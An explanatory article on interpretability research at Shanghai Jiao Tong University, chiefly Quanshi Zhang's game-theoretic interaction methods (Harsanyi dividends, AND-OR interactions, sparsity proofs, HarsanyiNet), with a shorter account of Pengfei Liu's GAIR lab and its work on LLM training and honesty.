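# Shanghai Jiao Tong University research on interaction-based interpretability and alignment

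## Who does this research, and what must a reader know first?

Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) has two research groups whose work bears on the safety of artificial intelligence. Quanshi Zhang leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, which looks for faithful descriptions of trained neural networks to explain why they give the outputs they do. Pengfei Liu leads the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), which trains and evaluates large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GAIR mostly works on changing models by choosing what to train them on, and it also develops ways of grading what they write. The two groups run separate programs, and their recent papers share no authors.

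Both groups work on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. No one writes the rules that the network learns this way, and researchers can't simply read them off the parameters.

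### Zhang's lab: from filters to interactions

Zhang studied machine intelligence at Peking University and received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014. He was then a postdoc under Song-Chun Zhu at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to his biography, *Quanshi Zhang*. At SJTU he first worked in the John Hopcroft Center for computer science. The center's early staff page, *Quanshi Zhang*, lists him as leading a group for explainable AI, with a background that also included robotics and data mining.

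His best-known papers of that period, from 2018, came from his collaboration with Zhu and Ying Nian Wu. They are about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for recognizing images. A CNN slides many small pattern detectors, called filters, across a picture, and each filter produces a map of where it responded. In an ordinary CNN these maps are messy because one filter may respond to several unrelated things.

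Zhang and his co-authors tried two remedies. They extracted the first, the explanatory graph, from an already trained CNN. It splits each filter's responses into separate patterns, makes each pattern a node, and links patterns that tend to appear together in a consistent spatial arrangement. The second, the interpretable CNN, changes the training. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers, each filter gets a penalty that pushes its map towards a set of template locations for a single object part. If this works, a filter represents the same part, such as an animal's head, across many pictures, without anyone having to label heads by hand.

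Zhang's 2019 slides, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, gave the practical motive. After a traffic accident, an engineer could get an explanation from a self-driving system and discover that one filter had misidentified a river as a road. Zhang also set a goal of accounting for most of the information in a network, perhaps 70 to 90 percent, though he thought a complete and accurate account would never come.

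Around 2020 the lab moved from asking what a single filter represents to asking how the parts of an input work together to produce the output. It took the mathematics from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. The lab began to explain networks through interactions. An interaction is a set of inputs together with the effect on the output that the method credits to their combination. The lab's own review, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Based on Game-theoretic Interactions*, by Zhou, Ren and colleagues, presents interactions as a way to connect two questions that researchers usually treat separately: what knowledge a network has learned, and how well it handles new data or inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

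The lab's goals have since become more ambitious. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) asked whether interactions could serve as a first-principles account of deep neural networks (DNNs, networks with many layers). In the program's newest statement, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) ask whether a small set of symbolic patterns can explain a network's inference both exhaustively and concisely. The target has also changed, so this is not a simple reversal of what Zhang said in 2019. He wanted then to account for the features in a network's middle layers, whereas an interaction accounts for the output. Zhang and colleagues hold that an interaction belongs to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons. They contrast this with mechanistic interpretability,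 which explains a network through its internal features and the computations that connect them. The lab began by assigning meanings to individual filters, but most of its explanations now work from outside the network.

Much of the group's current work concerns language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the interactions in models trained by different companies. Another line of work concerns generalization, and one of Zhang's doctoral students lists several 2025 preprints on it on the page *Biography and Research Interests*. In the long term, Zhang and colleagues hope for what they call communicative learning, in which people would inspect and adjust a network's patterns directly, in addition to training it on examples.

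Qihan Ren, Siyu Lou, Junpeng Zhang and Huilin Zhou are among the lab's regular co-authors. Lou also has a post at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, and Yao Yan, a co-author on the language-model work, is at Chongqing Normal University. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, lists Zhejiang University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among its affiliations. The lab has released code for several of its conference papers on GitHub, under the name Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning.

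Some of Zhang's former co-authors have taken the approach elsewhere. Huiqi Deng, now at Xi'an Jiaotong University, presented it to an AI safety audience in the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025). Wen Shen, at Tongji University in Shanghai, co-wrote *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) with Wang, Qin and colleagues. The paper applies interactions to distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one.

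### Scores, log odds and attribution

To explain an output as a sum of effects, the output must be a single number, or scalar. Most networks give many numbers at once. An image classifier gives one for each class, and a language model gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher therefore has to pick one quantity to explain, usually the network's confidence in a particular answer, and writes it as $v(x)$ for an input $x$.

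For language models, Lou and colleagues use the log odds of the token in question. If the model gives that token probability $p$, then

$$v(x) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0. With natural logarithms, 0.9 gives about 2.2, 0.99 gives about 4.6, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. Log odds can take any value, so one can keep adding contributions to them, which isn't possible with probabilities because they must stay between 0 and 1. When an answer has several tokens, Wang and colleagues first take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, because a plain product would shrink with every added token and lower the scores of long answers. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.4. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues allow either the log odds of the correct class or its logit, the raw value the network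 computes before converting its outputs into probabilities.

This choice matters because an explanation of this kind always explains a particular score, and the same model and words can give different results under a different score. Suppose a model starts at even odds, either of two words alone raises the probability to 0.9, and both together raise it to about 0.988. In log odds, each word adds 2.2 and the pair adds 4.4, so the combination has no effect beyond the sum of the two. In probabilities, each word adds 0.4. Adding both to the starting 0.5 gives 1.3, which is impossible, and the shortfall of about 0.31 looks like a strong negative effect of the two words occurring together.

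Before interactions, the usual way to explain a network's score was feature attribution. An attribution method gives each input variable, such as a word or an image patch, a number for how much it contributed to the score, and often displays these numbers as a heat map. One well-known method uses the Shapley value from game theory, treating the input variables as players and the score as their winnings. Each player's share is the average change in the score when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Computing this requires running the network with some variables absent. In practice, researchers mask these variables by replacing them with a baseline value meant to carry no information.

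Deng described two weaknesses of attribution in her talk. Many popular methods can produce the same heat map for "cat" as for "dog" on one picture, which makes it doubtful that the map reflects the basis for the network's output. And a map that marks a region as important does not show which features of that region the network uses. In her language example, a phrase containing "never", "fails" and "impress" is positive because "never" cancels "fails", which a list with one number per word cannot record. Zhang's lab does not reject attribution outright, and its review used game-theoretic interactions to compare fourteen attribution methods within one framework.

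Much of the lab's work also relies on the distinction between generalization and overfitting. A network generalizes if it does well on data it was not trained on. It overfits if it learns accidental features of its training examples, such as a watermark that appears on most of the horse pictures. The usual sign of overfitting is that performance on the training examples keeps improving while performance on held-out test examples stalls or gets worse. A network that does poorly even on its training examples underfits. Test scores can show that a network has overfitted, but not which learned patterns are responsible. Ren and colleagues set out to describe the change from underfitting to overfitting in terms of the interactions a network learns during training.

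### Liu and GAIR: from evaluation to agents

Liu came to the subject through evaluation. Before joining Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU), he was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. His GitHub profile from that time, *pfliu nlp*, features ExplainaBoard, a tool for identifying a language system's strengths and weaknesses, and BARTScore, which grades a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. SJTU's *Pengfei Liu* page lists him as an associate professor at its Qingyuan institute and includes evaluation among his research directions.

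GAIR was active by August 2023, the date of the oldest demo on its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That demo was for FacTool, a program that looks for factual errors in generated text. The lab also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Carnegie Mellon on *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), by Yang, Ethan Chern and colleagues, which is about training models to respond "I don't know" to questions they cannot answer. Chern has remained a central figure at the lab.

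Liu's paper list on Hugging Face, *Pengfei Liu*, also includes LIMA, a 2023 paper that proposed training a chatbot on a small set of carefully chosen examples. GAIR applied that idea to mathematical reasoning with LIMO in early 2025, and then to agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or code editor and using the results to decide what to do next. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present *LIMI*, their work on agents, as a continuation of LIMA and LIMO.

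The lab's institutional affiliation has also changed. Its Hugging Face page, GAIR's *SII*, describes it as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII). An unsigned directory of AI labs, labindex's *SII*, dates the institute to September 2024 and lists GAIR as its main AI research arm, with the financial technology company Ant Group and the startup Sand.ai as frequent collaborators. Liu keeps his SJTU affiliation, and the lab's papers usually list both institutions. Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the University of Science and Technology of China were partners on LIMI.

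In 2026 GAIR has mostly built agents and the data to train them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Agency*, look for training data for tasks with many dependent stages. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Dev*, reconstruct the course of software projects from pull requests (code changes that programmers submit for review) and train models on the result. By the summer GAIR also featured *Data Darwinism*, on preparing scientific data for pretraining, and *ASI-Evolve*, whose subtitle is "AI Accelerates AI". Most of this work aims to make models more capable. GAIR's work relevant to alignment is mainly its earlier papers on honesty and on models that judge other models, and the small-data experiments, which raise the question of how much of a model's behaviour a few examples can set.

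### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To do this well, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but the resulting system continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

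In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model further on prompts paired with the answers they want. The model learns in much the same way as before, but from far less text. For an agent, an example may be the whole record of a task, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each one a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the result. For open-ended writing, developers often use a second model trained on people's preferences. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning doesn't need good answers to copy, only a way to recognize them. But if the grader is faulty, the model will learn the grader's faults, which is one reason the quality of judge models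 matters for safety.

Alignment, in the broad sense, means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. *Alignment for Honesty* starts from the common summary that a chatbot should be helpful, harmless and honest. A helpful model does what the user needs, and a harmless one refuses to assist with, for instance, building a weapon. These goals conflict, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Yang, Chern and colleagues draw on the *Analects* of Confucius to define an honest model as one that answers when it knows the answer and admits when it doesn't, so refusing a question it could have answered is also a failure of honesty. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of honesty, because a model could meet it in full and still mislead people about its reasons or intentions.

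## How does an interaction explain a network's output?

To find the interactions behind a score, a researcher chooses about ten input variables, such as words, and runs the network with every combination of them masked. The researcher then calculates the effect of each combination from the resulting scores. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout.

### From masked inputs to interactions

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, work through the procedure for the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". Each of its six words can be present or masked, so there are $2^6 = 64$ versions, from the fully masked one to the original. They run the network on each version, record a score, in this case the log odds of the correct label, and calculate everything else from those 64 scores.

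Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ chosen variables, and let $v(T)$ be the score when only the variables in the set $T$ are present. Then $v(N)$ is the score on the original input and $v(\emptyset)$ is the score with every chosen variable masked. The effect of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. This is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in a 1963 paper on bargaining among many players. The formula takes the score for $S$, subtracts the scores for subsets with one variable fewer, adds back those with two fewer, and so on. The alternating signs correct for double counting.

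Two words, a and b, are enough to see how it works. Suppose the four scores are as follows.

| Words present | Score | Effect credited to exactly this set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 (the starting point) |
| a | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| a and b | 3 | 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

If the two words contributed independently, together they would score 1.5. They score 3, and the formula assigns the remaining 1.5 to the pair. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the benefit of variables acting together, beyond what they bring alone or in smaller groups. Word a also raises the score by 1 when b is masked and by 2.5 when b is present, and the difference is again 1.5.

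The interaction among three words is the score with all three present, minus the score with none of them present, the three single-word effects and the three pair effects. The lab also counts single-word effects as interactions, of order 1.

Effects can be negative. If the two words together had scored only 1.2, the pair's effect would be −0.3. That could mean that the words partly repeat each other or that one weakens the other, and the number alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of positive and negative effects from a network that recognizes three-dimensional shapes. For motorbikes, the combination of headlight and front wheel usually had a positive effect, while the combination of front wheel, middle frame and back frame usually had a negative one.

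### Why the effects always add up

The original scores can be recovered by adding the effects back together:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S), \qquad \text{with } I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset).$$

The sum includes only sets that lie entirely within $T$, because these are AND interactions and masking any one variable in a set removes that set's whole effect. In the example, masking b removes both the 0.5 and the 1.5 and leaves 1, which is the score for a alone. Ren, Li and colleagues illustrate this in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* with the sentence "I think he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. They draw six interactions for this sentence. Masking "green" removes "green hand", "is green" and "a green hand", while the other three still contribute to the score.

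This is universal matching: the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input, and not only on the original. It sounds like strong evidence that the interactions describe the network correctly. But if one uses all $2^n$ of them, it is an algebraic identity known as Möbius inversion. To see why, substitute the definition of $I(S)$ into the sum and collect the terms containing a particular score $v(L)$. If $L$ has $m$ variables fewer than $T$, the coefficient of $v(L)$ is

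$$\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k} (-1)^k = (1-1)^m,$$

which is 0 unless $m = 0$. Every score cancels except $v(T)$ itself.

This derivation doesn't require $v$ to be a trained network. An untrained network or a table of random numbers would also pass the test perfectly, because there are as many effects as scores and the formula just converts one list into the other. Li and Zhang (2023), both from the lab, warned in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concept behind them.

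The seven axioms that the lab often cites in the dividend's favour also hold for any scoring function, so they can't show what a particular network has learned. The symmetry axiom, for instance, gives equal effects to two variables that change the score equally in every context. Under the linearity axiom, adding the scores of two models also adds their effects. The axioms are still good reasons to choose this definition of an interaction over another, and the lab also proved that no other set of AND effects achieves universal matching.

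The lab's empirical claim is that a few interactions are enough to nearly reproduce a network's scores. Ren, Gao and colleagues call an interaction salient if its effect is more than 5 percent of the largest effect, and treat the rest as noise. If the salient interactions alone nearly reproduce all $2^n$ scores, they give an explanation much shorter than the full table of scores. The algebra doesn't guarantee that they will, but the lab has tried to prove that they must for trained networks that meet certain conditions.

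### What a Shapley value leaves out

Interactions make it easy to see where a variable's Shapley value comes from. In the two-word example, if a joins first, it adds 1 and b then adds 2. If b joins first, it adds 0.5 and a then adds 2.5. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.75 for a and 1.25 for b. In general, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

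where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$.

Harsanyi proved that one gets the same answer by dividing each interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

Word a keeps its own 1 and gets half of the pair's 1.5, which makes 1.75. Word b gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

This division loses information. A second network could score 1.75 for a alone, 1.25 for b alone and 3 for both. Its Shapley values would be the same as the first network's, but its words would not interact. A heat map of these values would look identical for the two networks, though half of the first network's score depends on the words occurring together.

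Deng, Zou and colleagues extended this idea to attribution in general in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). They used a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the variables' distances from their baseline values. A term can involve one variable or several, and adding up all the terms that involve exactly the variables in $S$ gives the Harsanyi dividend of $S$. They proved that each of the fourteen methods divides the effects of these terms among the variables, and that the methods differ only in the shares.

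Their example is a network that recognizes a study room. A book adds 3 to the score by itself, and a book, desk and lamp together add another 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of 2, or about 3.67. Occlusion-1, which masks one variable and measures how far the score falls, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, so the attributions add up to 9 although the score is 5.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing effects fairly among input variables. A variable's independent effect should go entirely to that variable, an interaction's effect should go only to its members, and the members' shares should add up to the whole effect. Occlusion-1 violates the third principle. A version that masks whole patches can credit a pixel with interactions that don't include it. According to their analysis, Gradient×Input and Grad-CAM treat the network as if it were linear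 and so allocate no interaction effects.

The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale satisfy all three principles, so the principles can't determine which one to use. Integrated Gradients divides a term according to the powers in it, so with baselines of zero, $x$ gets two thirds of $x^2y$ and $y$ gets one third. The Shapley value gives them half each. The two methods can therefore produce different heat maps for the same network. The mathematics also assumes a smooth network. Many real networks have sharp corners because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and Deng and colleagues treat a smoothed version as a stand-in for these.

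### Why the lab added OR interactions

AND interactions can describe any scoring function, but the description is sometimes very clumsy. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative.

Suppose that any one of three such words raises the score for "negative" by 1, and that a second or third adds nothing. Each single word then has an AND effect of +1. Two words together score 1 rather than 2, so each of the three pairs has an effect of −1. With all three words present, the singles and pairs add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple's effect must be +1 to bring the score back to 1. This simple rule therefore takes seven AND terms, and the same rule for ten interchangeable words would take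 1,023.

An OR interaction describes the rule in one term. Its effect counts when at least one of its variables is present, and disappears only when all of them are masked. For a non-empty set $S$, the formula is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T),$$

where $N \setminus T$ means every variable except those in $T$. An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. It has the opposite weakness, too, since a pure three-word AND needs seven OR terms.

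OR interactions on their own also satisfy universal matching. In the two-word example, their effects are 2.5 for a, 2 for b and −1.5 for the pair. When only a is present, its own effect and the pair's effect both count, and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, which matches the network's score. The pair's effect was +1.5 in the AND description and is −1.5 here, although the network and its four scores are the same. The sign of an interaction therefore means little unless one knows whether it is an AND or an OR interaction.

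The lab now uses both types in one AND-OR model:

$$h(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(S).$$

This raises the problem of how much of each score to explain with each type. For every masked version $T$, the researcher splits the score into $v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T$ and $v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T$, then applies the AND formula to one part and the OR formula to the other. Any choice of the numbers $\gamma_T$ reproduces the scores, so matching can't decide between them. Instead, the lab searches for the split with the smallest total effect:

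$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq N} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

Statisticians use the same kind of penalty in a method called LASSO because it tends to push many values to zero. For the three interchangeable words, the penalty is 7 for the AND description and 1 for the OR description, so the search selects the OR term.

The lab also allows a small error. Li and Zhang let the model miss each score by up to 5 percent of the difference between the original and fully masked scores. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 2 percent, and Zhang and colleagues use 2 percent of the average difference across inputs. Some tolerance is needed because the dividend formula amplifies noise, so tiny fluctuations in the output could otherwise show up as large high-order interactions. If each score carries independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, an interaction of order $k$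 has noise with variance $2^k\sigma^2$. At order 10, the typical error is 32 times as large as in a single score.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a short list of interactions could reproduce a network's scores. For language models and image classifiers they used ten variables, which gives 1,024 masked versions of each input and 2,048 possible effects. They kept only the 100 strongest effects and added a constant to make up for the missing ones. This accounted for about 99.7 percent of the variation in the scores (average $R^2$ of 0.997). A table of random numbers wouldn't compress like this, so the result reveals a property of the networks that universal matching alone does not.

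It is weaker evidence of which interactions a network uses. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same sentiment classifier, starting from different random values of $\gamma_T$, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. Only 11 to 21 percent were the same, depending on the interaction type and model size. They attribute this to the search reaching different local minima. But the objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the runs must have either reached equally good solutions or stopped before reaching the best one. Either way, a second run might give the user a largely different list of interactions.

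The researchers make the explanations more stable by analysing several models of the same task together. For each set of variables, the new objective mainly penalizes the largest effect found in any of the models. Once one model has a strong effect for a set, effects for that set in the other models add little to the penalty, so the search favours interactions that the models share. In one example sentence, two versions of the language model BERT shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions, up from 16 with the older method. Some of that increase arises because the search rewards agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that the two networks work alike.

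### How masking works in practice, and what it costs

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. To mask a word, the lab replaces its embedding with a fixed baseline embedding, such as that of a special token. If a word consists of several tokens, the lab must mask them all together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole words as variables because models divide text into tokens differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens and Qwen3-8B keeps it as one, so interactions between tokens would be hard to compare across models.

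For small pictures of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues choose eight patches of 3×3 pixels from the digit itself and mask them by setting their pixels to zero, the value of the black background. For larger photographs, Zhang and colleagues run the picture through the network's first few layers and divide the resulting feature map into a 5×5 grid of blocks. They use the ten blocks with the strongest average response as the input variables, and mask a block by replacing its features with a baseline vector. For three-dimensional objects, they mask a part by moving all its points to the object's centre.

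The choice of baseline affects every interaction effect, since each effect measures a change from the masked state. Ren, Li and colleagues therefore learn baseline values that minimize the number of salient interactions. Critics dispute whether a network's response to artificial, masked inputs shows how it handles ordinary ones.

Words that the researcher doesn't choose as variables stay visible in every version of the input. Chen and colleagues skip function words such as pronouns, and if more than ten meaningful words remain, they pick ten at random. In their next-word experiments, each input has at least 30 words, of which ten are variables and the rest form a constant background. The resulting interactions describe how those ten words combine in that context. They don't cover interactions among the background words, and a different choice of ten would give a different explanation.

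Researchers choose so few variables because each added one doubles the number of times they must run the network. Ten variables need 1,024 runs, 20 need about a million, and 100 would need more than $10^{30}$. When one of their tests required all 25 blocks of an image grid, Zhang and colleagues found the computation intractable and merged neighbouring blocks to get down to 13. With about ten variables, the method is practical but slow. Chen and colleagues report an average of 45 seconds per sentence for their pair of BERT models and 27 seconds per image for two small image classifiers. Researchers have since developed approximate methods for longer inputs.

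### HarsanyiNet

Computing exact Shapley values also takes exponential time, because in general they depend on all $2^n$ scores. Researchers usually approximate them by sampling some of the masked inputs. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead designed a network whose structure gives the exact values in a single run.

Each unit in HarsanyiNet represents an AND interaction among a known set of input variables. Masking any variable in that set makes the unit output zero, and variables outside the set can't affect it. Units in later layers combine units from earlier ones, and a later unit's set is the union of the sets below it. The network learns which units to connect during training. The final score is a weighted sum of all the units, so the network computes the interactions as part of the score, and computing Shapley values only requires dividing each unit's contribution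 equally among its variables. For instance, if a unit for eye, nose and mouth adds 1.8 to the score for "face", each of the three patches receives 0.6.

Chen and colleagues compared the results with Shapley values computed by brute force on 12 variables per image. The errors were around $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error. The network correctly classified 99.2 percent of handwritten digits and 89.3 percent of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. ShapNet, an earlier design with the same purpose, had two versions. The exact version reached only 20.5 percent on CIFAR-10 because its units could combine very few variables. The deeper version reached 73.5 percent, but its Shapley values were not exact. Accuracies were much closer on three tabular datasets, and the deeper ShapNet was slightly ahead on two.

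HarsanyiNet can't explain an existing network, because a developer has to adopt its architecture and train it from the start. The number of units also limits how many interactions it can represent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value isn't the best attribution method on every evaluation metric, and computing it exactly doesn't change that.

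## Why do only a few interactions matter?

Ten input variables allow 1,024 AND interactions, and mathematically all of them could be large. In trained networks, most are close to zero. Zhang's lab has twice tried to prove that this must happen under conditions that ordinary networks meet, first in the 2024 conference paper *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* and again in August 2026. Both attempts start from how a network's score changes as more of the input is removed, and neither depends on the network's architecture.

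### Three assumptions about masked inputs

Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average score over all versions of an input with exactly $m$ variables visible, minus the fully masked score. For a ten-word input, the average in $\bar u^{(3)}$ covers 120 versions. Ren and colleagues make three assumptions.

*Limited order.* No interaction involves more than $M$ variables, where $M$ is smaller than $n$. The researchers argue that a pattern of 100 variables that vanishes if any one is missing would usually be a sign of overfitting. In three language models, they found that high-order interactions, which involve many variables, were usually close to zero.

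*Monotonicity* means that the average $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ rises. A particular word can still lower the score, as long as showing more words doesn't lower it on average.

*Limited decay.* The score can't collapse too quickly when variables disappear. For some positive constant $p$, reducing the number of visible variables from $m$ to $j$ must leave

$$\bar u^{(j)} \ge \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^p \bar u^{(m)}.$$

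Halving the number of words shown must leave at least half the average score if $p$ is 1, and at least a quarter if $p$ is 2.

### From average scores to a count

These averages carry information about interactions because an AND interaction counts only when all its variables are visible. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of all effects of order $k$. Then

$$\bar u^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} q_{m,k}\, A^{(k)},$$

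where $q_{m,k} = \binom{m}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$ is the share of versions with $m$ visible variables that contain a given set of $k$. Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero, and limited decay keeps it at or below $m^p\,\bar u^{(1)}$. Ren and colleagues use these limits to show that each $A^{(k)}$ grows at most like $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent.

A small sum doesn't guarantee a small number of effects, since large positive and negative effects can cancel. The proof therefore needs the fraction that survives cancellation:

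$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}.$$

If an order has six effects of +1 and four of −1, they sum to 2 but have a total strength of 10, so $\eta^{(k)}$ is 0.2. Let $R^{(k)}$ be the number of order-$k$ effects with a strength of at least $\tau$. Then

$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the bound in the example is 20, and the true count is 10. Substituting the growth of $A^{(k)}$ gives a bound on the order of $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta^{(k)}|)$. The bound becomes much looser when positive and negative effects almost cancel, but Ren and colleagues argue that it stays well below the number of possible interactions unless $\eta^{(k)}$ is exponentially small.

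This argument has two gaps. First, $\eta^{(k)}$ is calculated from the interactions themselves, so the bound can't be used to predict how many there are before computing them. Second, the upper limit on $\delta$ involves dividing by another quantity. The proof shows that this quantity is nonzero but doesn't rule out values close to zero, so $\delta$ can be large.

The three assumptions don't guarantee sparsity by themselves. Suppose the score for a ten-word input depends only on how many words are visible. Each visible word adds 1, except the fifth and sixth, which add 1.5 each, so the full score is 11. This score satisfies all three assumptions, with $M = 9$ and $p = 1.43$. Effects of the same order all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. Yet 647 of the 1,024 interactions are salient at the lab's usual 5 percent threshold. The theorem still holds, but only because $\delta$ is large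 enough to push the bound above the number of possible interactions.

### Tests on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on text from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They took the first 1,000 sentences and chose ten words from each as input variables. They discarded inputs for which the model was unsure or predicted a word such as "the".

| Model | Inputs that satisfy monotonicity | Average $p$ | Average salient interactions | Average upper bound |
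|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 1.18 | 28.73 | 197.84 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 1.18 | 50.53 | 293.20 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 1.11 | 30.13 | 184.23 |

About 3 to 5 percent of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient, and the bound was roughly six to seven times the actual count. A small network trained on tabular data had 54.42 salient interactions on average, against a bound of 229.11. The counts varied widely, and for OPT-1.3B the standard deviation was about 52, well above the mean.

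The assumption of limited order ruled out very little in these tests. Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words.

Inputs that violated monotonicity had a higher average number of salient interactions, at 42.67 for OPT-1.3B, 79.71 for LLaMA-7B and 65.94 for Aquila-7B. Their interactions were still sparse even though the theorem doesn't cover these inputs, so monotonicity can't be the whole explanation.

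The counts also depend on how the researchers measured them. According to the paper's appendix, Ren and colleagues counted only AND interactions, after using an optimizer to adjust each score by up to 4 percent of the difference between the original and fully masked scores. The optimizer minimized the total strength of the interactions. This removes noise, but it also favours the result they were testing for.

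The threshold matters too. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that most effects below it are actually zero, since it would be a strange coincidence for dozens or hundreds of scores to almost cancel. But they also report that the strengths below the threshold fall off roughly exponentially, which looks more like a long tail of small effects than a clear gap between zero and nonzero effects. The choice of variables seems to matter less. For handwritten digits, interactions stayed sparse when the researchers enlarged the image patches from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7.

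### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues keep monotonicity but drop the assumptions of limited order and limited decay. In their place they assume smoothness. If $\bar v^{(k)}$ is the average score with $k$ variables visible, they require

$$\left|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. In words, the average gain from showing one more variable can't change abruptly. With ten variables and $C = 1$, a step that adds 0.1 to the score can be followed by one that adds at most 0.2.

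They also include OR interactions and let the explanation miss each score by up to $\epsilon$. An interaction counts as salient if its strength exceeds the same $\epsilon$. Their upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $M$ has a new meaning. One sums the effects of each order, separately for AND and OR, then adds up the absolute values of these sums. $M$ is the smallest such total that can reproduce the average scores to within $\epsilon$. As before, $\eta$ accounts for cancellation, but now across all orders together. Dividing $M$ by $\eta$ gives a total strength for the individual effects, which limits how many of them can be larger than $\epsilon$.

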